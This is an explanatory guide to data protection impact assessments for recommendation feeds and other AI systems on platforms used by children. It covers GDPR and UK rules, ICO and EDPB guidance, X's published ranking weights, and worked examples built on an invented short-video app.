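# Data protection impact assessments for AI and recommendation systems on platforms used by children

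## What a data protection impact assessment is and when a children's platform needs one

A data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a written analysis that an organisation must complete before it uses personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. The organisation describes what it plans to do with the data, explains why it needs to, identifies who could be harmed and how, and sets out its safeguards. The duty comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law that took effect in May 2018. The UK's version, the UK GDPR, has a matching article. Both laws place the duty on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In both, "processing" means anything an organisation does with personal data, from collecting a date of birth to training a model on viewing histories.

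On platforms that children use, much of this processing consists of software making guesses about users. A video feed predicts what a child will watch next, a chatbot adapts to what a child has typed, and an age-inference model estimates from behaviour whether the user is a child. A DPIA is the document in which the company responsible for such a system has to explain and justify it.

A company writes its own DPIA and normally goes ahead without asking anyone's permission. Under the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, organisations notified regulators of most of their processing, and regulators checked the risky kinds in advance. The GDPR replaced that arrangement with self-assessment (Rijo, 2026, *DPIA*). A regulator may read the DPIA years later during an investigation, or may never read it.

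### The four elements and the seven steps

Article 35(7) sets the minimum content of a DPIA:

- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- an assessment of the risks to people's rights and freedoms;
- the measures that the controller plans to take against those risks, including safeguards and security.

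The order matters because each element depends on the one before. To test necessity, a controller considers whether the processing achieves its purpose and whether a less intrusive method would too. If the description gives the purpose as "improving the user experience", almost any use of data will pass, since almost anything could improve somebody's experience. To test proportionality, the controller considers whether the benefits justify the effects on people's rights, which is hard to judge without knowing what the system does. Rijo notes that the law prescribes no format for assessing risk and that controllers commonly multiply likelihood by severity on rough scales.

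Besides covering the four elements, a controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, an in-house adviser with a degree of independence, if it has one. It must also seek the views of the people affected "where appropriate" and review the assessment at least when the risk changes. If a high risk remains after all the planned safeguards (the residual risk), the controller must consult the regulator before it starts the processing. An EU regulator then has eight weeks to give written advice and can take six more in complex cases, which is a long time for a software company to delay a launch.

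The UK regulator, long the Information Commissioner's Office and now the Information Commission, still goes by the initials ICO. It turns these requirements into a procedure in the second standard of its Children's Code, a statutory code with 15 standards for online services that under-18s are likely to use. The ICO's *Data protection impact assessments* gives seven steps:

1. Identify the need for a DPIA.
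2. Describe the processing.
3. Consider consultation.
4. Assess necessity and proportionality.
5. Identify and assess the risks.
6. Identify measures to mitigate the risks.
7. Sign off, record and integrate the outcomes.

Steps 2, 4, 5 and 6 correspond to the four elements of Article 35(7). The remaining steps cover whether the organisation recognises that it needs an assessment, whom it consults, and whether the findings change the product. The ICO wants child-specific questions included in every step and warns against adding them only at the end. It also wants the assessment finished before launch, while the design can still change, and repeated before any significant change to the processing. An external event, such as new public concern about a feature, can also be a reason to reopen the assessment.

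### When the duty applies

Under Article 35(3), three situations always require a DPIA. The first is systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The second is large-scale use of criminal records or of special category data, such as data on health or ethnicity, which has extra legal protection. The third is large-scale monitoring of publicly accessible areas. A video app with a personalised feed does not obviously fit any of them. It might fit the first, but the company could dispute whether choosing the next clip is a "decision" with significant effects.

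The argument would gain it little, because the three situations are only examples of a wider rule: processing likely to result in high risk needs a DPIA. EU regulators published nine criteria in 2017 for recognising such processing, and their joint body, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), endorsed them the following year. The criteria are:

- evaluation or scoring of people;
- decisions taken by software that affect someone's legal position or matter to them about as much;
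- systematic monitoring;
- data that are sensitive or very private;
- large scale;
- the matching or combining of datasets;
- data about vulnerable people, with children as a named example;
- innovative technology;
- processing that stops people from exercising a right or using a service.

Processing that meets two of the nine criteria usually needs an assessment, and sometimes meeting one is enough. A popular video app that ranks clips for teenagers by their past behaviour meets at least three, because it scores people, does so on a large scale and uses children's data. It may also meet the criteria for novel technology and monitoring.

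Regulators must also publish lists of processing that requires a DPIA. The ICO's list includes both using children's data for marketing, profiling or other automated decision-making and offering online services directly to children. From this list and the other criteria, the ICO concludes that any online service that children are likely to access must have a DPIA. It is explicit that this stage is only for screening. A company cannot skip the assessment because it believes its service is safe, since the assessment is meant to determine whether it is.

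Saying that a service is for adults does not remove the need for a DPIA either. Reddit had long barred under-13s in its terms of service, but it had no measures to check users' ages until July 2025. The ICO estimated that about 537,000 children used Reddit in the UK in 2024, including about 226,000 under 13. Leiu reports in *ICO’s age assurance expectations and the £14.5m Reddit fine* that the ICO found Reddit had carried out no DPIA before January 2025, and treated this as a separate ground for enforcement when it fined the company in early 2026. On the related question of age checks, Reddit had argued that young children were a small minority of its users and that it had not designed the platform to appeal to them. The ICO replied that the number of children was substantial, whatever their share of users. Reddit has said that it will appeal. If the ICO's reasoning stands, large general-audience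 platforms will find it very hard to argue that they have too few child users to matter.

The EU has no exact counterpart to the Children's Code, so controllers there use the nine criteria and the national lists to decide whether they need a DPIA. A large platform with young users nearly always does. The very largest platforms must also assess "systemic risks" under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (DSA). The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) says that a DPIA is likely to be mandatory once the provider has identified such risks.

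### Profiling and recommender systems

Article 4(4) defines profiling as any automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as interests, preferences, health, behaviour or location. This definition is broad enough to cover an app that works out from viewing times that a 12-year-old likes football clips, even if no employee ever looks at the result. Information that a system guesses in this way is called inferred data, as opposed to data that the child supplied.

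The law does not forbid profiling children, but Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under Recital 71, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, such decisions should not concern a child. The ICO reads this as a strong steer, not an absolute ban. It is debatable whether a recommendation feed makes decisions of this kind. The ICO thinks automated processing could have a significant effect if it influences a child towards poor food choices and so damages the child's health, though this guidance predates the UK's February 2026 changes to its rules on automated decisions. The EDPB does not rule out that showing particular content through a recommender system is a decision under Article 22, notably where the consequences for the person can be serious. Whether or not Article 22 applies, profiling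 children is enough to require a DPIA in the UK.

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders what each user sees. It collects signals such as what a user watched, for how long, and what she skipped, liked, shared or searched for. A model trained on the past behaviour of many users then predicts how she will react to each item it could show her, and a formula combines those predictions into a score used to rank the items. For example, an invented video app scores each clip by adding the probability that a user finishes it, five times the probability that she likes it and ten times the probability that she shares it. For a 13-year-old, the model predicts these probabilities to be 0.70, 0.05 and 0.01 for clip A, and 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02 for clip B. Clip A scores 0.70 + 0.25 + 0.10 = 1.05 and clip B scores 0.50 + 0.50 + 0.20 = 1.20, so B comes first, although she is more likely to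 finish A. If the company cuts the weight on likes from five to one, the scores become 0.85 and 0.80 and A comes first, even though the predictions are the same. Whatever she does with the clip she is shown becomes a new signal for later recommendations.

### Assessment and audit

A DPIA is an assessment rather than an audit, though people often use the terms interchangeably. It sets out the controller's own reasoning in writing, mostly before the system runs. An audit tests a system against stated criteria and is usually done by someone other than the system's designers. For example, one entry in *Children's rights*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, lists a control measure (tools that inform children of their rights and help them exercise those rights), the legal risk if the measure is missing, and ways to meet the regulator's expectations. One way is to make the tools easy for children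 to find, which an auditor can check by opening the app and looking for them.

A DPIA contains many statements of fact. Suppose a video app's DPIA states that autoplay is off by default for under-16s, that the feed ignores searches about dieting, and that the age model mistakes no more than one 12-year-old in twenty for an adult. Anyone with the right access can check these claims by looking at the settings, running test accounts that pose as children, and trying the model on users whose age is known. Other statements in the DPIA are judgements that facts can inform but no experiment can settle, such as whether the pleasure of a personalised feed justifies keeping a year of a child's viewing history.

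A DPIA contains claims that can be tested, and much of its value depends on whether anyone tests them. The controller writes it before launch, so many of the claims are forecasts, which can be honest and still turn out wrong. An assessor can usefully ask what observation would show each sentence to be false, and a sentence such as "we take children's wellbeing seriously" fails that test.

### The rules in late 2026

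The basic duty to carry out a DPIA is settled, but the EU's paperwork for it is changing. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) is a standard form for the whole Union, which the Board adopted in draft on 10 March 2026. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) announced it on 14 April and opened a consultation until 9 June. Use of the form is voluntary, and controllers may keep their own method of analysing risk. After the consultation, Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB Publish Template DPIA* reported that the Board was reviewing the responses and would then adopt a final version, but it does not appear to have done so by early December 2026. Once the form is final, national regulators are to adopt it either as their only template or as a master that their own templates must be consistent with.

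The EDPB's DPIA template, even as a draft, is useful to anyone who wants checkable claims. A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes draft DPIA template for public consultation* explains that the controller must separate the risks of the processing as designed from those of accidents and abnormal events. This is valuable for a recommendation feed because much of the worry about feeds concerns what they do when they work as intended. The controller must also tie each risk to particular measures and state whether each is planned, partly in place or fully in place. The controller then reassesses the residual risk and records one of four outcomes: approval, conditional approval, rejection or referral to the regulator.

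A larger change may come from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. It would replace the national lists with EU-wide lists of processing that does and does not need a DPIA, and add a common template and method. Matheson's *EDPB adopts common DPIA template* notes that the EDPB's voluntary template could then become compulsory. Under the Commission's proposal, the EDPB would draft the lists, template and method, and the Commission would revise and adopt them. A June 2026 draft of the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) would instead let the EDPB establish and publish them, with the Commission having the option of adopting the template. The draft would keep existing national lists valid until the new ones appear, and would not change the duty to assess or the four elements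 of Article 35(7).

None of this is law. The member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but talks cannot begin until the European Parliament adopts its own. Rijo (2026), in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*, found no date for a vote and more than 1,000 amendments under consideration. For now, a controller in the EU must follow the current Article 35 and its national regulator's list. If the Omnibus passes, children's platforms should check whether the list of processing that needs a DPIA names the profiling of minors.

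In the UK, section 81 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, in force since 5 February 2026, adds a duty to Article 25 of the UK GDPR, which covers building data protection into the design of a service. A provider of an online service that children are likely to access must now take account of the "children's higher protection matters" when deciding which technical and organisational measures are appropriate. The first is how best to protect and support children when they use the service. The second is that children merit specific protection, because they may be less aware of the risks and of their rights, and that they have different needs at different ages and stages of development. Preventive and counselling services are exempt. According to the 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law*, the amendment came from Baroness Kidron, honorary president of the children's rights group.

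Much of this wording is familiar. Recital 38 of the GDPR already made the point about children's lower awareness of risk, and the Children's Code already told companies to consider different ages. The Act gives both the force of an operative article. According to Leiu, the ICO's guidance is that a service that conforms to the Children's Code meets the new duty, so a company that already followed the Code should have little to add. Section 81 does not amend Article 35, but a DPIA is the natural place for a controller to show that it took these matters into account. A UK platform will now struggle to show this if its DPIA treats everyone from 8 to 17 as one group called "minors".

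## Describing the algorithm: what the written account must contain

A usable description of a recommendation feed follows the data through the system and records at each stage the personal data that go in, the inferred data that come out, the version of the model, its supplier and the person responsible. A sentence such as "We use viewing data to personalise content" may be accurate, but nobody could judge the feed from it because it leaves out which data the company collects, what it infers from them, what result the software is designed to produce and who can change that aim.

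The informative part of a feed algorithm built to maximise engagement (likes, replies, shares and so on) is its configuration, such as which signals it uses and how the company defines engagement. The code matters less. After Twitter published part of its ranking code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* pointed out that such feeds follow a well-known template. A company can describe the configuration without publishing any code.

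Suppose an invented short-video app has 1,000,000 monthly users, 200,000 of them aged 13 to 17. It does not admit under-13s, asks for a date of birth at sign-up and shows one advert after every ten videos. Each user sees about 100 videos a day, so the teenagers see 20 million in total. A fault that affects one video in a thousand would reach them 20,000 times a day.

### Following the data through seven stages

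A description that lists only what users tap, such as likes, would miss other data that companies collect. This includes signals users never knowingly give, such as how long they pause on a clip before scrolling on, and data fetched from elsewhere in the company's systems. For example, X (formerly Twitter) states in the documentation for its May 2026 code that its feed software loads the user's IP address, followed topics, mutual follows and a history of what it has already shown them.

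The next stage turns signals into inferred data. In the example app, these are a score for each of 400 topics and an estimate of the user's age band. Some inferred data have no name. Many recommender systems represent each user by an embedding, a long list of numbers that the model adjusts during training until it predicts the user's behaviour well. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of X's August 2026 code made with the help of AI, X combines a stored representation of this kind with the user's recent activity. An embedding is a set of guesses about a person, so the description should list it, along with what somebody could work out from it. Otherwise a company might sincerely report that it infers nothing about its users, because no engineer has labelled any of the numbers "likes football" or "anxious".

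Large apps cannot score their whole catalogue for every user, so they first select candidates. X, for example, gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from the rest of the platform. The description should name each source of candidates and state whether it differs for children, because a video that never becomes a candidate does not have to be filtered out later.

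Ranking then orders the candidates by score. Companies often adjust the scores afterwards, and the description should include these adjustments. X cuts the score of a second post by the same author to 62.5% and that of a third to 43.75%, so that one prolific author cannot fill the feed. If a company promises to limit runs of videos about dieting in a children's app, the app's configuration ought to contain a similar number, and the DPIA should include it.

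Filtering removes items that the user should not see. X does much of this after ranking. The system picks 50 posts, checks them and shows 35. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that X applies 26 fewer checks to posts from accounts the user follows, because a mistaken removal would hide something the user had asked for. This may be sensible for an adult, but a 13-year-old who follows an account that promotes extreme diets would lose protection where she most needs it. A children's app therefore has to state whether its own filters work this way.

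The app logs what it showed and how the user responded. If each entry includes the score and the model version, someone can later reconstruct why a 14-year-old saw a particular video. Temporary copies also count as storage. X keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them when the user refreshes the feed, so a change in the user's behaviour may not affect the ranking until the copies expire.

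Finally, the company retrains its models on the logs. It should record whose data it uses, how far back the data go, how often it retrains and who approves the new version. Data tends to be put to new uses at this stage, because logs kept for ranking are also convenient for training an advertising model or a chatbot. In *Data protection impact assessments (DPIAs)*, another part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects companies to explain how they will prevent such "function creep".

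For the example app, the inventory might look like this, with every entry invented:

| Stage | Personal data used | Inferred data or output | Version and supplier | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting signals | Seconds watched, skips, likes, shares, "not interested" taps, searches, date of birth, IP address | Approximate location, from the IP address | Event list 14, in-house | Head of data engineering |
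| Inferring traits | Last 90 days of signals | Scores for 400 topics; embedding; age band | Interest model 6.1, in-house; age model 2.3, outside supplier | Head of personalisation; head of safety for the age model |
| Selecting candidates | Topic scores, embedding, accounts followed | About 1,000 videos | Selection model 3.0, in-house | Head of personalisation |
| Ranking | Embedding, last 200 videos watched | Five predictions and a score per video | Ranking model 8.2, in-house; weights of 1 October 2026 | Product director for the feed |
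| Filtering | Age band, accounts blocked | Videos removed from the list | Safety classifier 4.4, outside supplier; rule set 31, in-house | Head of safety |
| Logging | Videos shown, scores, responses | A record of what holds each user's attention | Log format 9, on a cloud provider's servers; kept 12 months | Head of data engineering |
| Retraining | Last 90 days of logs, including those of teenagers | New versions of the in-house models | Weekly, in-house | Head of machine learning |

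Even a short inventory can reveal mismatches. This company retrains on 90 days of logs but keeps them for 12 months, so it will have to explain why it keeps them for the other nine. The last column matters most for ranking because a product director can change a weight in an afternoon without collecting new data or replacing the model, so the change may not prompt the company to reopen its DPIA.

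### What the ranking weights show

In symbols, the weighted sum of predictions that ranks each video is:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ is the predicted probability of the first action, such as a like, and w₁ is the weight on that action. Some terms replace the probability with an expected amount, such as the number of seconds the user will watch. By choosing the weights, the company decides which outcomes the feed is meant to produce.

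Suppose the app's full formula keeps the earlier weights for finishing, liking and sharing a clip, and adds two terms: 0.1 points for each second the 13-year-old is likely to watch, and a weight of −20 on the probability that she taps "not interested". Clip A lasts 50 seconds and clip B lasts 20.

| Term | Weight | Prediction for A | Points for A | Prediction for B | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
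| Seconds watched | 0.1 | 40 | 4.00 | 15 | 1.50 |
| Finishes | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Likes | 5 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Shares | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 0.02 | −0.40 | 0.005 | −0.10 |
| Total | | | 4.65 | | 2.60 |

Clip A scores much higher than clip B, although she is half as likely to like or share it and four times as likely to say that it does not interest her. Viewing time decides the result, despite having the smallest weight in the table. Without the viewing-time term, B would win by 1.10 to 0.65. When the term is included, the probability that she likes B would have to rise from 0.10 to 0.51 for the clips to tie.

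If the company's stated purpose is to show teenagers videos they enjoy, this formula fits that purpose badly. The company could reply that people watch longest what they enjoy most. That may be true, and the company could check by asking a sample of teenagers which clips they were glad to have seen.

A term that adds a lot to a video's score does not always affect the ranking. If a child were likely to watch every candidate video for 30 seconds, the watch-time term would add 3 points to each score and leave the order unchanged. So it helps to record, next to each weight, how often the order changes when the company sets that weight to zero.

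X's published weights are easy to misread. Social Media Today, drawing on an analysis by the Business Insider reporter Truman Dickerson, listed a like at 0.5, a repost at 1, a reply at 5 and copying a post's link at 20, with −43 for "not interested" and −234 for reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply predicted probabilities for one particular viewer, and that rare actions need large weights to have any effect. Many people therefore erred in concluding that one report cancels 468 likes. With invented probabilities of 5% for a like and 0.01% for a report, the like adds 0.025 points and the report subtracts about 0.023. Viewing time has a weight of only 0.004 per second, but an expected 30 seconds would add 0.12 points, almost five times as much as the like. The real contributions depend on how X scales its predictions, which is a good reason to ask a company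 for typical contributions as well as weights.

A single weight can also cause harm that nobody intended. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter’s Open Source Algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, put the 2023 value of a reply at 27 retweets, or 75 if the tweet's author answered it. People reply when they are angry. 404 Media's *X’s Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* quotes a post by Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, saying that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of users seeing "ragebait", posts designed to provoke. X responded by favouring replies to friends, which Bier called a 15x boost. In the August code, the bonus for mutual follows adds 15 to a weight of 5, which makes the weight four times as large. If both refer to the same change, as seems likely, even a senior manager's summary could not be relied on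 in place of the configuration.

The DPIA should also date each weight. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary on X's code releases, a user called Mick listed five values for the "not interested" weight between August and early December 2026, going from −43.2 to −55.72. Over the same months, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708. The penalty grew in size but fell relative to a like, from about 86 times its weight to about 79 times, so a version log with only one of the two weights would be misleading. Mick also found that one switch was missing from the public code, which left it unclear whether a new rule against posts that fish for replies was in force. A DPIA should state the settings in use and list any features that engineers have built but not switched on.

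The company's tests can also show the algorithm's purpose. The ICO expects the DPIA to document an AI system's purpose and the most important criteria in its specification and testing (*Governance and accountability in AI*). For a feed, the key criterion is the one used to decide whether a new model replaces the old one. If the example app launches whichever version raises average viewing time, it will drift towards longer viewing even if nobody changes the weights.

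### What regulators want in the description

An inventory of this kind would suit a feed for any audience. For services that children are likely to use, the ICO lists sixteen further points in the Children's Code, several of which concern the business more than the software:

- who the users are: whether the company is designing the service for children, whether children are likely to use it anyway, their age range, and any plans for age checks or parental controls;
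- who gains: the intended benefits for children and the commercial interests, its own or a third party's, that the company has taken into account;
- what the service does: any profiling or automated decisions, geolocation, nudge techniques, special category data and inferred data;
- the setting: current public concerns about online risks to children, industry standards, duties under equality law, and research on the development and wellbeing of children in the age range.

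The company behind the example app could put numbers on its commercial interests, which are easy to leave vague. One advert after every ten videos means ten adverts a day for each teenager and two million a day for the age group, so longer viewing brings in more money. Putting that figure next to the weight on viewing time would explain the feed better than a statement of values. The company might also list its nudges, which are design features that steer users towards the option it prefers. Examples include autoplay, which starts the next clip unless the user stops it, and notifications that call back a teenager who has been away for a day.

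The entries on inferred data and special category data need reading together because, if one of the 400 topics is diabetes or gay relationships, a high score may amount to special category data about a child who never disclosed anything. The account should also divide users into narrower age bands than "13 to 17" and give the number in each.

The ICO's *What are the accountability and governance implications of AI?*, last revised in March 2023, lists what an assessment of AI should describe. The list includes the data flows, the stages at which automated decisions may affect people, the number of people involved, the source of the data, how far people would expect the processing, and any margin of error that could make the processing unfair. If the example app's age model placed 5% of the 13-to-17-year-olds in the adult band, 10,000 teenagers would lose the settings meant for them. An overall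 accuracy figure of 95% would not show whether the errors affected teenagers or adults.

Companies must also record how much humans are involved and at what stage. For the example app, the company would record that no employee sees a ranking before the user does, but that moderators review videos users report. Because most readers will not understand a full technical account, the ICO suggests keeping two versions, one for specialists and one that explains in plain terms how the input data relate to what people see. Companies should also show the plain version to children and parents when consulting them.

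For bought-in models, the same guidance lists decisions that may make an organisation a controller, including the choice of training data, what the model predicts, the features it uses, its key parameters, the trade-off between different kinds of error, and the arrangements for testing and updates. A company can record who made each decision. In the ICO's example of a firm that sells predictions from its own model, the firm is likely to be the controller for training the model, and the client for the predictions about its own users. The example app's age model fits that pattern. If the supplier also uses the teenagers' data to improve its product for other clients, it has a purpose of its own, which the description must include.

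Part 1 of the EDPB's draft template covers similar information in the EU. The controller lists each item of personal data, marks whether it is special category data, links each purpose to the data it needs, and adds any secondary uses. The controller then describes the nature, scope and context of the processing and divides it into phases, each marked as collection, use, storage, sharing or deletion, ideally with a diagram. The seven stages fit naturally here. The rest of part 1 covers the technical means behind each phase and any codes of conduct that apply. The preceding part records the version history, the tasks of each supplier that acts as a processor, and what the controller has left out of the assessment and why, so a company that assesses its feed but not its age model would have to disclose that there.

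The EDPB's *Explainer* (2026) counts "APIs and models" among the supporting assets that a controller should list if their compromise could seriously affect people, so the ranking model and the age model both need entries. The controller should also state how often the processing recurs from the person's point of view, which for a teenager on the example app is about 100 times a day. But the EDPB's template is for processing of every kind, and part 1 has no dedicated field for inferred data, what a model predicts or ranking weights, so a company could fill in every box and leave all of them out. The DPD en xarxa's *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines a DPIA with an assessment of fundamental rights, gives about five pages to describing the AI system. An EU controller can get much the same result by attaching a stage-by-stage table to the EDPB's form.

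### Signs of a poor description

A vague purpose is the easiest fault to spot, and some of the regulators' own examples have it. The ICO has published sample DPIAs for invented businesses, and the ICO's *Step 2* for a children's tablet includes analytics to improve products and "customer experience" among its purposes. The ICO's *Step 2* for an online toy shop is similarly vague, though it does specify about 100,000 users, 45% of them children. The EDPB's explainer asks for specific and explicit purposes but then offers "user experience" as an example of a goal. For the example app, the weights support a purpose that someone could test: "to choose which of about 1,000 videos to show a user next, so that users watch for longer and see more adverts".

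Another bad sign is a personalised feed whose description lists no inferred data, because an app cannot personalise a feed without predicting what the user will do. The ICO's tablet sample classes even software that adjusts a game's difficulty to a child's play as profiling, and switches it off by default unless the game is educational. A feed that predicts five reactions to every video involves more profiling than that.

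If a description gives no version or date, nobody can tell which system it describes. A DPIA that copied X's weights in August would have been wrong by late September. An assessor can ask the company for the model version and weights now in use and compare them with the document. Finding that nobody at the company can produce them is more serious than finding that the table is outdated.

DPIAs often give the least detail about suppliers' models. In the ICO's tablet sample, the use of viewing history to recommend YouTube Kids videos gets one line in a list of cookies, with no explanation of how the recommendations work. The ICO acknowledges that the sample does not examine responsibilities shared with other companies, and notes that the manufacturer's choices enabled Google's processing. A real platform should at least record the supplier's name, the model version, the data it sends to the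 supplier, the output it receives, and any question the supplier refused to answer. Some suppliers will refuse to answer most questions, which limits what any DPIA can establish. The ICO advises, as good practice, that a company choose a different system if it cannot tell whether a bought-in one complies with data protection law.

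## Testing whether profiling children is necessary

Once a company has described its feed, it has to justify the data the feed uses. Under the necessity test, it must show that the processing achieves its purpose and that nothing less intrusive would. It can test much of both by running the feed on more data and on less, and comparing the results.

The wording of the purpose can determine the test's result in advance. If the purpose is "to provide a personalised feed", profiling is necessary by definition. The ICO's *Profiling*, which is standard 12 of the Children's Code, rejects catch-all purposes such as "providing a personalised service" as not specific enough. A testable purpose names a result that a feed could produce with or without a profile, such as "to help users find a video they want to watch".

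Getting users to watch for longer and see more adverts is the purpose that fits the example app's ranking weights, and it also avoids the circular reasoning. Profiling may well be necessary for it. But when assessing proportionality, the company would then have to argue that selling more adverts justifies tracking what 13-year-olds watch. It therefore has an incentive to state a more acceptable purpose in the DPIA while still pursuing the commercial one. An assessor can check whether the company's necessity test measures the same outcome that the company uses to decide which models to launch.

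### What the law requires

Every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases under Article 6 of the GDPR. Three could plausibly cover a feed: the user's consent, a contract with the user, and the company's legitimate interests. The last two apply only where the processing is necessary. A company that relies on consent must still assess necessity in its DPIA and limit the data to what the purpose needs. Children under 13 in the UK also need a parent's consent. In the Netherlands the age is 16, according to ILP Lab's *Children and Data Protection*, a report for the Dutch consumers' association, so the example app would need parental consent for many of its Dutch users.

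The leading case on necessity is *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 4 July 2023. Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta combining Facebook accounts with data from its other services and from outside websites and apps. One question was whether Meta needed the data to perform its contract with users, since it offered them personalised content. The Court held that processing must be "objectively indispensable" to the main purpose of the contract, not just useful, and that there must be no workable, less intrusive alternative. In paragraph 102 the Court accepted that people find personalised content useful, but said that personalisation "does not appear to be necessary" for a social network, because the company could offer an equivalent service without it.

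That passage makes it harder for any company to defend the claim that its feed is indispensable, but it has limits. The Court left the final finding to the German court, and the National Law Review's *What kinds of processing are necessary* points out that paragraph 102 gives an opinion on the facts, which the Court normally uses only as context. The case concerned data gathered across many sites, while the example app uses what people do inside the app. A video app could also argue that, unlike a network built around friends, it offers personalisation as the service itself. UK courts may take post-Brexit EU judgments into account but do not have to follow them. Even so, the company bears the burden of proof and would have to show that its main service could not exist without the profile.

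The test for legitimate interests is slightly different. The company must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the user's interests must not override it. Processing fails the necessity condition if the company could reasonably achieve its aim "just as effectively" by less restrictive means. A company can argue that a slightly worse feed is not as effective, and a regulator can reply that collecting years of data for a slight improvement is unreasonable.

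The Court called for particular attention to children when balancing interests. It held that Meta could not rely on legitimate interests for personalised advertising, and it doubted that "product improvement" could justify processing on Meta's scale, particularly where the user is a child. ILP Lab goes further and argues that platforms should base children's content only on preferences that the children state themselves. This is a campaigning position and not settled law, but a company ought to test the alternative it suggests.

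In the UK, standard 12 also requires companies to switch profiling off by default for children unless they can show a compelling reason to have it on, taking account of the child's best interests. They need not offer a setting for profiling that is essential to the core service the child has asked for. According to the ICO, this exception applies only if switching off the profiling would leave no service to use. Behavioural advertising that pays for a service almost never qualifies. Companies must also provide a separate setting for each type of profiling, so that a teenager can accept video recommendations and refuse targeted adverts.

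The ICO's *Profiling for content delivery and service personalisation* gives three examples of compelling reasons to have profiling on by default: meeting a legal duty such as safeguarding, preventing child sexual exploitation or abuse, and age assurance. Standard 12 adds recognising that a disabled child needs subtitles and, in some cases, personalising news over which the company has editorial control. Neither list includes showing teenagers more clips they like, and although the lists are only examples, features provided for commercial reasons will normally have to be off by default. If a company cannot protect children from harmful recommendations, it is not allowed to profile them for recommendations at all, even if a child wants to turn the feature on.

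### Comparing three feeds

In its draft template, the EDPB asks the controller to evaluate whether the processing is effective and the least intrusive option, and to provide evidence, for example about the alternatives it considered. The controller must also justify why it needs each item of data and how long it keeps the data.

The ICO's sample assessments set a lower standard. The ICO's *Step 4* for a children's game states that the processing achieves its purposes and "does not go beyond what is reasonably necessary to achieve these purposes". *Step 4* for an online toy shop has the same sentence, apart from a step number. The game does no profiling, while the shop uses customers' orders and browsing to email them recommendations. Both forms include the question of whether there is another way to achieve the same outcome, but neither sample answers it. This matters little for the game,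 which anonymises its play data at once, but the shop could at least have considered sending everyone the same newsletter. A platform that copied the sentence into a DPIA for its feed would be claiming that its processing is necessary without having tested whether it is.

The company behind the example app could properly test whether profiling is necessary by randomly assigning its teenage users to three versions of the feed for a month, with the same safety filters on all three. At the end of a session, it would ask a sample of them whether they found something they wanted. Any results given for this example are invented.

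| Feed | Data used to choose videos | Sessions in which users found something they wanted | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No profiling | Accounts followed, plus videos popular with everyone | 62% | |
| Current session | The same, plus what the user has watched, skipped and liked since opening the app | 70% | 8 points |
| Full history | The same, plus 90 days of signals, 400 topic scores and the embedding | 72% | 2 points |

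Signals from the current session account for 8 of the 10 points that separate the best feed from the worst. If each teenager opens the app five times a day and sees 20 videos each time, those signals produce two more successful sessions per teenager every five days. Using the full history adds one more every ten days, but requires the company to hold about 9,000 viewing records for each teenager (100 a day for 90 days), or 1.8 billion in total. A feed that uses only the current session needs about 20 records per teenager and can delete them when the session ends.

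These results would make it hard to rely on a contract, since the feed without profiling is a workable service. For the same reason, the company could not easily claim under standard 12 that switching profiling off would leave no service. Under legitimate interests, it could still argue that 70% is not "just as effective" as 72%, but it would then have to show that the difference outweighs the children's interests. The feed based on the current session is less intrusive, but it still predicts interests from behaviour, so it is also profiling and needs its own justification and setting.

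How closely a less intrusive feed must match a profiled one is partly a matter of choice. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (Leysen, Favier and Goethals, 2025) looked for the smallest part of each user's history that would keep a recommender's accuracy above a chosen share of its original level. The study used two fairly simple models and three public datasets of film ratings and music plays. When 98% of the original accuracy was required, the histories could be cut to between 15.5% and 67.3% of their full size, depending on the model and dataset. When 100% was required, one model needed at least 97.8% of the data and the other at least 88.2%. The paper concludes that technical choices such as the threshold effectively define which data count as necessary.

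In the example app, the session-based feed achieves 70/72, or about 97.2%, of the full feed's success rate, so the history would be unnecessary if the company required 97% but necessary if it required 98%. A company should therefore set the threshold and record its reasons before it sees the results. Leysen and colleagues also start from a complete history and work out what to remove, so their method is better suited to deciding what a company can delete than what it should never have collected.

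The comparison leaves out a feed based on preferences that children select themselves, which the ICO's audit toolkit suggests as an alternative to profiling. The example app could test a feed based on topics that teenagers pick from a list and can change at any time. If that feed succeeded in 69% of sessions, the gain from using session signals would shrink from 8 percentage points to 1.

The company also needs enough data to detect a small difference. If two feeds have success rates p₁ and p₂, and the company surveys n sessions on each, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about:

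1.96 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / n]

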